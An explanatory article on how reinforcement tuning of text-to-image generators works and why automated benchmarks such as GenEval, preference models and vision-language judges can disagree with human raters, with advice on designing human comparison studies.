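# Why human raters and automated benchmarks can disagree about image generators tuned with reinforcement learning

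## How image generators are tuned with reinforcement learning and then scored

A text-to-image generator produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images. The trained generator is usually competent but still makes mistakes. For example, it may paint a convincing harbour at dusk but include four boats when the prompt asked for three. Reinforcement tuning is a further stage of training that aims to reduce such mistakes. The generator makes some images, each image gets a score, called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring images more likely.

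After tuning, evaluators can test whether the generator improved by showing people images from the old and new versions or by running automated benchmarks. Sometimes people prefer one version while the other scores higher on the benchmarks. What the tuning does to the model helps explain how this can happen.

### From noise to an image

Most of the generators in this line of research are diffusion models or closely related flow-matching models. Both turn random noise into an image over a series of small steps. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (Kim and Cho, 2026) briefly explains rectified flow, the version of flow matching used in the Stable Diffusion 3.5 generators.

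Training takes a real image $x_0$ and a sheet of pure noise $x_1$ of the same size, and blends them:

$$x_t = (1 - t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

At $t = 0$ the blend is the image, and at $t = 1$ it is only noise. The network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the caption, and predicts the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the image to the noise. To make a new image, the sampling program starts from fresh noise at $t = 1$, gets a velocity from the network, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats until $t = 0$. Kim and Cho use 40 steps for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The "image" here is a compressed representation, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end. Many diffusion models predict the noise instead of the velocity, but the loop is much the same.

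Some steps in generating an image affect its score more than others. In *TempFlow-GRPO*, He, Fu and colleagues (2025) added randomness at a single step and measured how much the scores of the finished images varied, using 200 prompts with 24 images each. The variation was largest in the first three steps and had nearly vanished by the seventh. They think the early steps settle the picture's structure and the late ones refine its detail.

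At every step the generator also has to take account of the prompt, and the usual way to strengthen the prompt's influence is classifier-free guidance. The network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler mixes them:

$$v = v_{\text{without}} + s\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $s = 1$ the result is the prediction made with the prompt. Above 1, the formula exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Higher values tend to make images match the prompt more closely but vary less and, eventually, look less natural. Kim and Cho generate their test images at $s = 7$.

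Changing the guidance setting $s$ changes a generator's images without any training, which is easy to overlook when comparing two generators. According to verl-omni's *Flow-GRPO* (2026), the documentation of a software package for this sort of tuning, the tuned model can learn the effect of guidance, so users can switch guidance off in both training and testing. Comparing the original model with guidance to the tuned model without it would therefore mix the effect of tuning with the effect of the guidance setting.

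### One round of Flow-GRPO

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, began as a method for training language models. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to flow-matching image generators. The ordinary sampler for these generators is deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same image and the individual steps have no probabilities for training to raise or lower. *Flow-GRPO* replaced it with a sampler that adds a little fresh noise as it goes, designed to keep the overall distribution of partly finished images at each point the same.

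Each round then follows the steps below, which are nearly the same as the loop that *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the generic recipe for flow models.

1. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt. Liu and colleagues use groups of 24.
2. The reward function scores each finished image.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean score from each image's score and divides by a standard deviation. The result is the image's advantage.
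4. The program adjusts the network so that the steps behind images with a positive advantage become more probable, and the steps behind images with a negative advantage less so. A limit on how much credit any one change can earn keeps the adjustment small.
5. The same adjustment includes a penalty for moving away from the original model.

In practice, each round covers many prompts. He et al., who copied the Flow-GRPO set-up for their comparison, used 48 groups of 24 images per round, or 1,152 images in total.

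The published formula for the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R(x^i, c) - \text{mean}\big(\{R(x^j, c)\}_{j=1}^{G}\big)}{\text{std}\big(\{R(x^j, c)\}_{j=1}^{G}\big)}$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $G$ is the number of images in the group, $x^i$ is the $i$-th image and $R(x^i, c)$ is its reward. The index $j$ runs over the images in the group, and "mean" and "std" are the average and standard deviation of their rewards. The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which image $i$'s reward is above or below the group's average. Every sampling step that produced the image is assigned the same advantage.

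The advantage therefore doesn't depend on the absolute level of the reward. If all 24 images are poor, the best of them still get a positive advantage, and training makes them more likely.

The published formula divides by the standard deviation of the group, but the code that Liu and colleagues released reportedly divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, meaning all the images for all the prompts in the round. The evidence is indirect. He and colleagues compare their method with plain Flow-GRPO and with a version that uses the group's standard deviation, which they call "an improved baseline". That label would make little sense if the plain version already used the group's standard deviation. Anyone reproducing a result should check the setting in the code.

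Suppose four images for one prompt earn rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and four images for another prompt earn 0.52, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.50. If each group uses its own standard deviation, the best image gets an advantage of about 1.4 in both groups, although the gap in rewards is fifty times smaller in the second. If both groups use the standard deviation of all eight rewards, the best image gets about 2.0 in the first group and 0.04 in the second. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation can therefore magnify meaningless differences. *GARDO* (2025) describes this problem for reward models that give near-identical scores to similar images. For language models, *REINFORCE++* (2025) recommends dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch for stability.

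The batch's figure may not always work better. He and colleagues also ran a comparison with PickScore as the reward. PickScore is a preference model, a network trained on people's choices between images to predict which one people would prefer. Their own method beat plain Flow-GRPO by about 1.7% and the group-wise version by about 1.0%, so the group-wise version did better than the plain one. However, they measured this with PickScore itself, so the result shows how fast the reward rises, not whether the images improved.

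The penalty in step 5 is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In Flow-GRPO, the program compares the velocities that the tuned and original networks predict from the same point at each step, and the penalty grows with the square of the difference. A coefficient, $\beta$, sets how much the penalty counts against the reward. The generator can change a lot to raise its score when $\beta$ is small, but hardly changes when $\beta$ is large. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a change is good or bad, so it holds back real improvements along with damage.

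*DiffusionART* (2026) distinguishes the family of tuning methods that includes Flow-GRPO from another that works on finished images and includes DiffusionNFT. DiffusionNFT adds noise back to each image and trains the network towards the images that scored above the prompt's average and away from those that scored below it. In both families, the reward alone determines which images count as good.

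### Two things to judge

One generated image can be better than another in at least two ways, image quality and prompt fidelity. Image quality is how realistic, coherent and appealing the image is, regardless of the prompt. Prompt fidelity is how closely the image matches the prompt, including the objects, their number, colours and positions, and any written words.

In a hypothetical pair of images for the prompt "three green apples to the left of a blue teapot", image A has better image quality and image B has better prompt fidelity. Image A could pass for a photograph, with soft window light and believable porcelain, but it contains only two apples. Image B has three green apples to the left of a blue teapot, but the apples look like moulded plastic, their shadows fall in different directions, and the teapot's spout merges into the table. Someone who wants a picture for a café wall will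 probably choose A, while someone making a counting worksheet for a primary school needs B.

If a study only asks raters which image is better, each rater has to decide how to strike that balance, and the answers won't show how they did it. A benchmark's design fixes the balance in advance. GenEval, a widely used test of prompt fidelity, runs an object detector on the image and applies rules about number, colour and position, so it would very likely pass B and fail A. If most raters then chose A, neither result would be wrong, because the raters would have judged which image was better overall, while GenEval measures prompt fidelity.

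The two properties overlap in extreme cases. If the apples in B were drawn so badly that nobody could recognise them, the image would have lost prompt fidelity as well as quality, though a detector might still count them as apples.

### Where the judgments come from

People are the obvious source of scores, since the images are made for them, but human judgment is slow and expensive, and it varies between raters. Automated scores are the usual substitute. Some come from rules applied to the output of a detector or a text reader, as in GenEval, and others from preference models such as PickScore. When such a score is used as the target for tuning, it is called an external reward because something other than the generator computes it.

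Kim and Cho instead propose an intrinsic reward, based on the generator's own predictions. Their measure, self-confidence, is how accurately the generator recovers noise added to an image it has just made. This requires no annotators or outside model. Whether high self-confidence goes with good images has to be tested separately.

All of these can be used to check a generator, and nearly all can also be used to train one. Problems start when the same score is used for both. Suppose an object detector sometimes counts a round green smudge as an apple. This hardly matters in an untuned generator, because such smudges are rare and nothing makes them more common. During tuning, however, an image in which a smudge brings the apple count up to the number requested gets a positive advantage, and the update makes smudges a little more likely. After thousands of updates, the score has risen partly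 because the generator counts better and partly because it produces more smudges that the detector mistakes for apples. The score alone can't be used to separate the two effects. Raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

A score used as the training target is therefore no longer an independent check. The gain it shows may be entirely real, but human raters or a held-out metric (an automated score not used in the tuning) must confirm it.

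### A result that needs checking

The best-known result of Flow-GRPO dates from 2025. Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval's scorer as the reward, and its accuracy on GenEval went from 63% to 95%. He and colleagues reprint the scores for each type of task:

| GenEval task | Before tuning | After tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
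| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Matching attributes to objects | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |

Position and counting account for nearly two thirds of the overall gain. These are large changes on things that the original model did badly, and it would be surprising if they were all an artefact of the detector. (The 95% was also not the ceiling for long: He and colleagues reached 97% with their modified method in the same year.)

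Still, every row in the table concerns prompt fidelity, and Liu and colleagues used the same scorer for the reward and the test. They also did this in a companion experiment on written words in images, where accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. They report no human study, so their figures don't show whether people would prefer the tuned model's images.

When the tuning was repeated without the KL penalty, measured image quality dropped, but the drop did not show in GenEval scores. GenEval accuracy still reached 95%, while the score on DeQA, an automated measure of image quality that was not part of the reward, fell from 4.07 to 2.77.

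## What automated scores measure and how far to trust them

GenEval doesn't measure image quality, so its score didn't reflect the fall in the DeQA score. No automated score measures everything, and what each one misses depends mostly on how it is calculated.

### Object detectors and text readers

*GenEval* (2023), by Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, has 553 short prompts that cover the six types of task in Flow-GRPO's results. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, describe how the scoring works. An object detector trained on COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs of everyday scenes, marks each object in the image with a box and an outline. Rules then decide whether the image passes:

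- For counting, the number of detected objects has to match the number in the prompt, which is always two, three or four.
- For colour, the program cuts out the object, masks the background and uses CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to pick a colour from a list of ten.
- For position, the program compares the coordinates of the two boxes, with a minimum distance and a limit on how much they may overlap.

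These rules reject some good images. If an object has holes, like a bicycle wheel, the background shows through and can distort the colour estimate. A suitcase drawn correctly under a table has a bounding box mostly inside the table's, so it probably fails the overlap rule.

Scores for written words start with a text reader, a program that turns the lettering in an image into characters. The usual reward compares the result with the words the prompt asked for:

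$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{target length}}\right)$$

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. If the prompt asks for a sign that reads HARBOUR and the text reader returns HARBUOR, the edit distance is two substitutions. The target has seven letters, so the score is 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71. If the sign showed the word twice, spelled correctly both times, the seven extra letters would lower the score to 0.

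Other formulas treat the same sign differently. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 4,000 Chinese and English prompts, uses several of them side by side. One counts only pieces of text that match perfectly, so HARBUOR gets 0. Another ignores the order of the characters, so HARBUOR gets 1. A third measures only whether the characters are legible, so a clearly painted sign that read BAKERY would get full marks. A claim that a generator "improved at text" therefore needs to include the formula used.

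The text reader's mistakes affect all of these scores. Conventional readers sometimes split one line into several. Liang and colleagues found that vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, tend to read a misspelled word as the correct one. This error is worse for scoring because it inflates the score. For some of their measures, they use a reader that its developers trained specifically to avoid it.

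### CLIPScore and the LAION aesthetic score

CLIP turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, or vectors, and its training makes the vectors of matching images and captions point in similar directions. CLIPScore measures how similar the directions are:

$$\text{CLIPScore}(x, c) = w \cdot \max\big(0,\ \cos(E_{\text{image}}(x),\, E_{\text{text}}(c))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $c$ is the prompt, the two $E$s are CLIP's vectors for them, and $w$ is a constant that only rescales the score.

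CLIPScore works for any prompt and needs no rules, but a single vector holds little information about which property belongs to which object. For the prompt about three green apples and a blue teapot, an image of blue apples and a green teapot would probably get almost the same CLIPScore as a correct one, because all the right objects and colours are present. Liang and colleagues show such failures, in which two subjects swap colours and CLIPScore stays high. CLIP's text input is also limited to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the last requirements of a long prompt may have no effect on the score.

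The LAION aesthetic score uses CLIP's image vector too. A small network on top of it predicts how people would rate the image's looks on a scale from 1 to 10. The prompt isn't an input, so the score doesn't penalize an attractive image for showing the wrong thing.

The aesthetic score does fall when a generator breaks down. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained generators on corrections suggested by a vision-language model. One of their comparison methods broke the generator FLUX.2-klein, and its aesthetic score dropped from 5.47 to 4.05. Scores differed little among versions that still worked. Their own method changed the score by at most 0.13 on each of the three generators, although prompt fidelity rose a good deal on two.

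### Preference models

The preference models used most often in this research are built on different networks. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are adapted versions of CLIP, ImageReward starts from another image-and-caption network, and UnifiedReward starts from a full vision-language model. The usual training loss for a pair of images made for the same prompt is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x_w, c) - r(x_l, c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

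where $x_w$ is the preferred image, $x_l$ is the other one and $r$ is the model's score. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that people prefer $x_w$. If both images get the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred image scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is only 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, so training pushes the scores apart in the right direction.

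A preference model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two images in each pair. Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change the loss, so a score of 24 from one preference model can't be compared with 1.6 from another. A preference model also combines everything that affected people's choices into one number, so a higher score doesn't show whether the images became prettier or more faithful to the prompt.

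One measure of how often these models agree with people is concordance, the share of image pairs that a score ranks in the same order as the reference judgment. Chance is 0.5. Liang and colleagues collected human judgments on 2,000 pairs, each with two images from different generators for the same prompt. On aesthetic quality, concordance was 0.52 for ImageReward, 0.53 for HPSv2 and 0.57 for its successor, HPSv3. They did not test PickScore or UnifiedReward.

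These results are barely better than chance, but the test put preference models at a disadvantage in two ways. The raters judged aesthetics separately from prompt fidelity, while preference models were trained on choices that mix the two. ImageReward and HPSv2 also date from 2023, and the images came from far more capable generators, including FLUX.2 and GPT-Image-2. Liang and colleagues were also comparing these models with their own scorer, which gave them a reason to prefer a test on which it did well. Still, anyone who uses preference models to judge a current generator is applying them to the same sort of images. Liang and colleagues think ImageReward favours vivid colours and strong styles and overlooks distorted limbs and faces. They report that human raters show a similar bias at first glance, so some of the model's bias may come from the human choices used in training.

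### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can score an image by answering questions about it. VQAScore is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" when asked "Does this image show {prompt}?" TIFA uses a language model to turn the prompt into several questions, and its score is the share that the vision-language model answers correctly.

Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues designed for GenEval 2, combines the two. It asks one question for each "atom" of the prompt, meaning each object, attribute, count or relation, and records the probability $p_i$ that the judge gives to the right answer. There are two ways to average the probabilities over the $N$ atoms:

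$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{GM} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N}$$

AM is the ordinary average, and GM is the geometric mean, which falls sharply if any one probability is low. The benchmark then averages these values over all prompts and usually reports them on a scale from 0 to 100.

"Three green apples to the left of a blue teapot" has six atoms. Suppose an image gets only the count wrong, and the judge gives the count a probability of 0.05 and the other five atoms 0.95 each. The arithmetic mean (AM) is 0.80 and the geometric mean (GM) is 0.58. A person who accepts an image only if every atom is right would give it 0. The partial credit in GM may explain why it was higher than the strict human score for all eight generators in Kamath and colleagues' study. For example, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 22.8 on GM and 14.3 with human raters, and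 Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6 and 31.0. GM is useful for comparing generators, but it doesn't measure the percentage of images that satisfy the prompt.

Kamath and colleagues tested how well each method separates images that people accepted from images that they rejected. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted image scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Their own scorer, Soft-TIFA GM, reached 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. Differences in prompt length make this task easier. GenEval 2's prompts have three to ten atoms, and generators usually succeed on the short ones and fail on the long ones. A method can therefore reach a high AUROC partly by scoring images for long prompts lower, which doesn't help in choosing between two images for the same prompt.

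Questions about the prompt also miss anything the prompt didn't mention. Li and colleagues demonstrated this by also instructing their vision-language critic to describe every scene as a vintage film photograph. One of the training methods they compared passed this style on to FLUX.2-klein. The share of its images that looked like vintage photographs rose from 3.8% to 94.2%, while its GM on GenEval 2 improved from 23.5 to 28.5. *DynEval* (2026) assesses prompt fidelity and image quality together because existing automated evaluators miss some failures or score them inconsistently.

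A model judge can also give an overall mark, or look at two images and choose the better one. Liang and colleagues tried several such judges for aesthetics and found problems with each. Judges that subtracted points for flaws gave most images a 7 or 8. Judges that first described the image freely became too critical and reported flaws that weren't there. When forced to choose between two images, judges made up reasons for a preference, and in side-by-side comparisons the choice could depend on which image was on the left.

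The final version of the judge compares each image with reference images that experts had sorted into six levels of quality. It then repeats the comparison with left and right swapped. An image with a badly formed body or object can't get a high level, however attractive it is. The judge's concordance with people was 0.61, slightly better than that of the preference models.

Some published checks look far more reassuring. In *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark of world knowledge, the automated judge's answers to individual yes/no questions matched human labels about 98% of the time on 50 sampled cases. For *GENIUS* (2026), which tests reasoning in image generation, five experts rated 100 images, and the judge's average error was between 0.06 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 2. In both cases, the benchmark's developers were testing the judge they had chosen for it.

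High agreement on single questions is also easier to reach than it seems. People accepted 82% of the atoms in Qwen-Image's pictures for GenEval 2, so a judge that answered "yes" to everything would have agreed with them 82% of the time. Even a judge that is right on 98.4% of questions would get all ten questions about a ten-atom prompt right only about 85% of the time, if its errors were independent. The GENIUS images came from two generators, Nano Banana Pro and Bagel, so a high correlation with experts would be easy to get if one generator was much better than the other.

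An automated judge's accuracy also varies by type of question. In *IGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for infographics, Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with human annotators on 2.5% of questions about titles but on 12.12% of questions about whether the graphic showed its data correctly, mostly because the model missed subtle errors.

The choice of judge can affect a score more than the tuning does. Li and colleagues used two judge models to answer the same questions about the same images. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium a GM of 19.6, while InternVL3.5-38B gave it 35.4. The gain from their training method varied much less, at 11.1 points with Qwen3-VL-8B and 12.5 with InternVL3.5-38B. A difference between two generators may be meaningful when the same judge scored both, but scores from different judges can't be compared.

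### Ranking generators and ranking images

Liang and colleagues also used the 2,000 human-judged pairs in WeGenBench to compare whole generators. For each automated score, they ranked 16 generators by their average across all their images, then compared that ranking with the one from human judgments.

| Score | Pair-level AUC | Picks the same image as people | Rank correlation over 16 generators | Average rank error |
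| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Aesthetic quality* | | | | |
| ImageReward | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 5.25 |
| HPSv2 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 4.88 |
| HPSv3 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 4.75 |
| WeGenBench, comparison with reference images | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 2.06 |
| *Prompt fidelity* | | | | |
| FG-CLIP 2 (a newer relative of CLIP) | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 2.81 |
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 1.88 |
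| WeGenBench, checklist of questions | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.75 |
| WeGenBench, deductions for errors | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 1.25 |

The pair-level AUC measures how well the gap between two images' scores predicts which one people preferred, where 0.5 is chance. It excludes pairs that were tied in either the human ratings or the scores. The next column covers only pairs without a tied score. The rank correlation is Spearman's, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The last column is the average number of places by which a generator's rank is off. A random ranking of 16 generators would be off by 5.3 places on average, so ImageReward's ranking was about as good as a random one.

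The best judge of prompt fidelity had a rank correlation of 0.91 with people but a pair-level AUC of only 0.75. Averaging explains most of the difference. Suppose a score gives a higher value to the image from the slightly better of two generators on 60% of prompts. The score is unreliable on any single prompt. But if its errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the average over 25 prompts ranks the two generators correctly about 90% of the time, and the average over 100 prompts does so about 99% of the time.

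Averaging only removes errors that vary from prompt to prompt. If a score is consistently higher for one generator's images because of their look, adding more prompts won't remove that bias. This may explain why HPSv3 had a far lower rank correlation than the WeGenBench judge for aesthetics (0.24 against 0.83), even though their pair-level AUCs were almost the same (0.60 against 0.63).

The table favours WeGenBench's own judges to some extent. They give whole-number marks or levels, so they often tie, and both pair-level columns leave out those ties. This makes a judge look more accurate if the tied pairs are the hard ones. For the deduction judge, Liang and colleagues also trained several versions on expert reviews and kept the one that agreed best with human marks.

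Even if the 0.91 is accurate, it describes the ranking of 16 generators from many different developers. Someone evaluating reinforcement tuning usually wants to compare a generator with a slightly altered copy of itself, and the true difference between those two may be much smaller. The pair-level figures are more relevant when the score serves as a reward. In Flow-GRPO, the reward ranks 24 images that one generator made for one prompt, and these are likely to be more alike than two images from different generators.

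### Benchmark drift

A benchmark can become less consistent with human judgment as image generators change and its automatic scorer does not. This is called benchmark drift. When GenEval came out, its results matched human judgments on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the annotators were unanimous. Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight generators released since 2022, using the majority judgment of three people on whether each image matched its prompt.

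| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

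GenEval's score was slightly too high for the oldest generator and 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (differences are calculated from unrounded scores). The latter error is much larger than the 2- or 3-point gains that papers often cite as progress.

Some of this growth would have happened even if the detector had stayed equally reliable. A scorer that misjudges 17% of good images and 17% of bad ones would give Stable Diffusion 2.1 about 45 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image about 78, not far from their real GenEval scores of 44.8 and 75.4. When the generator is weak, the bad images the scorer passes roughly cancel out the good images it fails, but a strong generator makes few bad images, so nearly all the errors lower its score. A small difference in the table therefore doesn't prove that GenEval judged individual images well.

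A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the detector evidently works better on some generators' images than on others'. People rated Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image almost equally, but GenEval scored Gemini 6 points lower, and also below Bagel. Such variation is a serious problem for a benchmark used mainly to compare generators.

GenEval has also become too easy. People accepted at least 94.8% of the images from each of the last four generators in the table when the generators received longer, rewritten prompts. On GenEval 2, which has longer prompts, the best generator got every atom right in only 35.8% of images.

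Flow-GRPO's 95% on GenEval looks a little strange given this drift. People accepted 93% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures, but GenEval passed only 75% of them, so following the prompt is probably not enough to reach 95%. The tuned generator must also have learned to make images that the detector handles well. This could be harmless, for example if the generator draws objects further apart, but it suggests that part of the rise from 63% came from images that people would have accepted anyway.

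In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) present a method that inspects each image and edits or regenerates it until it appears to meet the prompt. They had GPT-5.5 recheck 227 images that GenEval had marked as failures, and it accepted 190 (84%). If GPT-5.5 was right, most of these failures were GenEval's mistakes.

However, the judge was GPT-5.5 rather than a panel of people, and a lenient judge would produce the same result. The audit covered only images that GenEval had failed, so it can't show how many bad images GenEval passed. Mun and colleagues also had a stake in the result, because EPIC had scored below two competing methods on GenEval. The audit's result is in the same direction as that of Kamath and colleagues' human study, which is much stronger evidence.

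Replacing the detector with a vision-language model doesn't end the problem. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three versions of the Qwen vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each version agreed well with people on images from generators older than itself and less well on images from newer ones. They measured agreement with AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of good images in the way that the difference between two totals does, so this is better evidence that the judges are less reliable on newer images. Soft-TIFA declined less, perhaps because narrow questions about single atoms are easier to answer for unfamiliar images, but they warn that it may also drift with time.

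### Differences that come from chance

Scores also vary by chance. The seed is the number that determines a generator's starting noise, so a new seed gives new images and a slightly different score. Li and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for GM on 400 GenEval 2 prompts, in points on a 0-to-100 scale.

Many trained versions of each generator were scored twice, with one image per prompt. Both runs used the same seed, but differences in numerical rounding and image batching changed the images. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the differences between the two scores had a standard deviation of 1.81 points over 82 versions. Each difference contains the noise of two scores, so dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the noise in one score, about 1.3 points. For FLUX.2-klein, the noise in one score was 2.4 points. With four images per prompt, the noise halves to about 0.6 points for Stable Diffusion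 and 1.2 for FLUX.

These estimates may be too low. The calculation treats the two runs as independent, but images that start from the same noise may still resemble each other, so new seeds could produce larger differences.

Even if the scores are taken at face value, their noise is large compared with many claimed improvements. If two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium were equally good and each generated one independent image per prompt, their scores would differ by more than 3.6 points about one time in twenty. For FLUX.2-klein, the figure is 6.7 points. With four images per prompt, the figures fall to a little under 2 points for Stable Diffusion and a little over 3 for FLUX.

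Scores also vary between repeated tuning runs, and testing on more images doesn't reduce that variation. When Li and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT as a comparison method, GM rose from 19.6 to an average of 20.0, but the standard deviation between runs was 1.7, so a single lucky run could have looked like a real improvement. Among methods that still worked on average, scores varied most on FLUX.2-klein, where repeated runs had a mean of 22.4 and a standard deviation of 6.3. One run could score well above the original generator's 23.5 and another well below it.

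## Designing a human comparison of two generators

Human raters can notice problems that an automated score cannot detect, but their answers depend on the study's design. Papers have often left out many details of that design. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers, mostly from computer vision conferences held between 2017 and 2022. Only 20 included a human evaluation. Of those, 18 reported the number of samples judged, 11 the number of raters, five the instructions, four the number of ratings per sample and three the pay. None reported how well the raters agreed with each other.

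Some newer papers report much more. *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) and *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) both give the number of raters, the number of labels per image and the agreement between raters. Two good examples don't show that reporting has improved across the field, though, and finding out would take another survey.

### Choosing the prompts

The prompts determine which abilities a study can test. A random sample of real users' prompts shows how tuning affects everyday use, but very few of them may ask for an exact number of objects, so a study of counting needs prompts written to test it. Liang and colleagues tried to cover both needs in WeGenBench. They divided their general prompts into 16 kinds of scene, in proportions that reflect real usage, with a minimum number for each kind. They also graded every prompt on five levels of difficulty, based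 on how many things it mentions and how many constraints it sets.

It makes sense to test a tuned generator with two sets of prompts. If the training prompts were about counts and positions, new prompts of the same type show whether the generator learned a general skill. Ordinary prompts show whether the tuning damaged anything else. Neither set should contain prompts used in training.

A fixed rule for drawing the prompts stops researchers from choosing ones that suit their own model. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), for example, drew 100 prompts at random from each of four categories in an existing benchmark (photos, paintings, anime and concept art). It split the 400 prompts into eight survey forms and gave each form to three raters. At $15 per rater, the ratings cost $360.

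The choice of prompts can change which generator wins. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, had people rate how well four generators followed two sets of about 1,000 prompts. Stable Diffusion XL had the highest average rating on prompts taken from existing datasets, although its lead over Muse was not statistically significant. Muse came first on prompts the researchers designed to cover a list of skills.

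Some prompts are hard to judge. Wiles and colleagues mention "A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf", which requires knowing what this Scottish soft drink looks like, and "a futuristic sculpture", which has no clear standard. Removing such prompts makes the answers more consistent, but the remaining prompts may also be easier to draw. It is safer to remove the hard-to-judge prompts before anyone knows which generator is winning.

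### Making the images

Raters should see unselected images from each generator. Hand-picked images show what a patient user could get, but they can hide a large difference between the generators. Suppose one generator satisfies the prompt in 50% of its images and another does so in 70%. If someone picks the best of four independent images from each, the success rates rise to 94% and 99%.

Both versions of the generator should start from the same noise for each pair. A tuned generator is a modified copy of the original, so the same noise and prompt will often lead to similar compositions. Raters can then judge what the tuning changed, with less influence from chance differences such as a better camera angle in one image. Yin and colleagues also matched the noise wherever the software allowed it when they compared generators with their faster replacements. The number of steps, resolution and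 guidance scale should match too, unless the aim is to compare each version at its recommended settings.

If the raters have time for 400 pairs, one pair for each of 400 prompts usually gives a better estimate of how the generators compare overall than four pairs for each of 100 prompts. Images for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so another pair for the same prompt adds less information than a pair for a new one. Several pairs per prompt are more useful for finding which prompts cause problems.

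Raters can't detect a loss of variety by comparing one image from each generator. If a generator starts to draw nearly all cars in the same colour, each car may still look fine and match the prompt. To look for such changes, Yin and colleagues generated 64 images per prompt from each model and compared the distributions of colours. In a human study, raters could compare a set of images from each generator for the same prompt.

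### Showing the pairs

Otani and colleagues had people rate each image separately on a scale from 1 to 5. They acknowledge that raters find it easier to compare images and tend to answer more consistently when they do. But they object that an image may win only because the other image is bad, and that baseline models soon go out of date. These objections matter less for reinforcement tuning, where the original generator is the natural baseline. A pairwise comparison shows directly whether the tuned version is better, although it can't show whether both versions are poor.

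Raters shouldn't know which generator made which image, since they may expect the newer one to be better. Elfatairy and colleagues hid both the generator and the expected answers. The software should also randomly choose which image appears on the left. Then, if some raters tend to choose the left image when unsure, their habit will affect both generators equally.

Display size can also affect the result. Otani and colleagues found that some studies showed every image at 256 × 256 pixels, while others mixed the resolutions of different models. At 256 pixels, small text and malformed fingers are hard to see, and a difference in size can reveal which model made an image. Showing both images at the same size and letting raters zoom in avoids these problems. Small images are appropriate if people will only see them as thumbnails.

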